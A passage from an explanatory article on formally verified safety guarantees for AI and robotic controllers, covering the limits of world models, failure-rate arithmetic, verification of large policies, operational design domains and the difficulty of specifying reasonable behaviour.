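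Many of the doubts about these guarantees concern the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to dangerous decisions. Leahy and colleagues add that engineers can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about.

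Assigning probabilities to different models doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose a verifier proves a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something that causes failures at 10⁻⁴ per hour. The expected rate is at least 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the proved figure. To claim 10⁻⁸ for the real system, the engineers would need far more than 99 per cent confidence in their model, and they would have to justify that confidence with the same limited tests.

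A second obstacle is that current policies are large, which makes them hard to verify. A third is that people often disagree about what a machine should do, or specify it incorrectly.

The proposal still has an advantage over testing alone because it requires engineers to state their assumptions. Other people can then challenge those assumptions, and monitors can check some of them during operation. The camera studies, which give an idea of progress on learned controllers, combine a trained world model, an exact specification and a sound method of bounding networks, but each covers a single manoeuvre in a simulated scene. The world model for a general-purpose assistant or household robot would have to cover far more.

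### Challenges from 2024

Leahy and colleagues listed problems for future research, and progress on them has been uneven. One was to connect different levels of description. A rule such as "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves recognising the pedestrian, deciding to stop and operating the brakes, each of which needs a different kind of model. The runway and braking studies of 2025 and 2026 combine perception and motion in a single calculation, and the vancomycin proof combines a network verifier with a proof assistant. None of this work includes an agent that chooses among goals.

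Car makers use the term *operational design domain* for the roads, weather and times of day that a driving system is meant to handle. Leahy and colleagues want similar descriptions of the conditions in which machines should work in less orderly places, such as homes. The physical ranges in Akinwande and colleagues' generator are a small step towards this, because they make one part of such a description exact enough for a proof.

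Specifying requirements looks much harder. People expect a human driver or porter to do something reasonable when no rule covers the situation, and engineers don't know how to write "reasonable" as a specification. Leahy and colleagues call for standards that turn ethical, legal and social expectations into properties a verifier can check. They suspect that existing languages can't express some of these properties and that others may be undecidable. If a cart stops in front of a fire exit because its monitor found no safe way forward, even a perfect model of the corridor wouldn't determine what the cart should do next.
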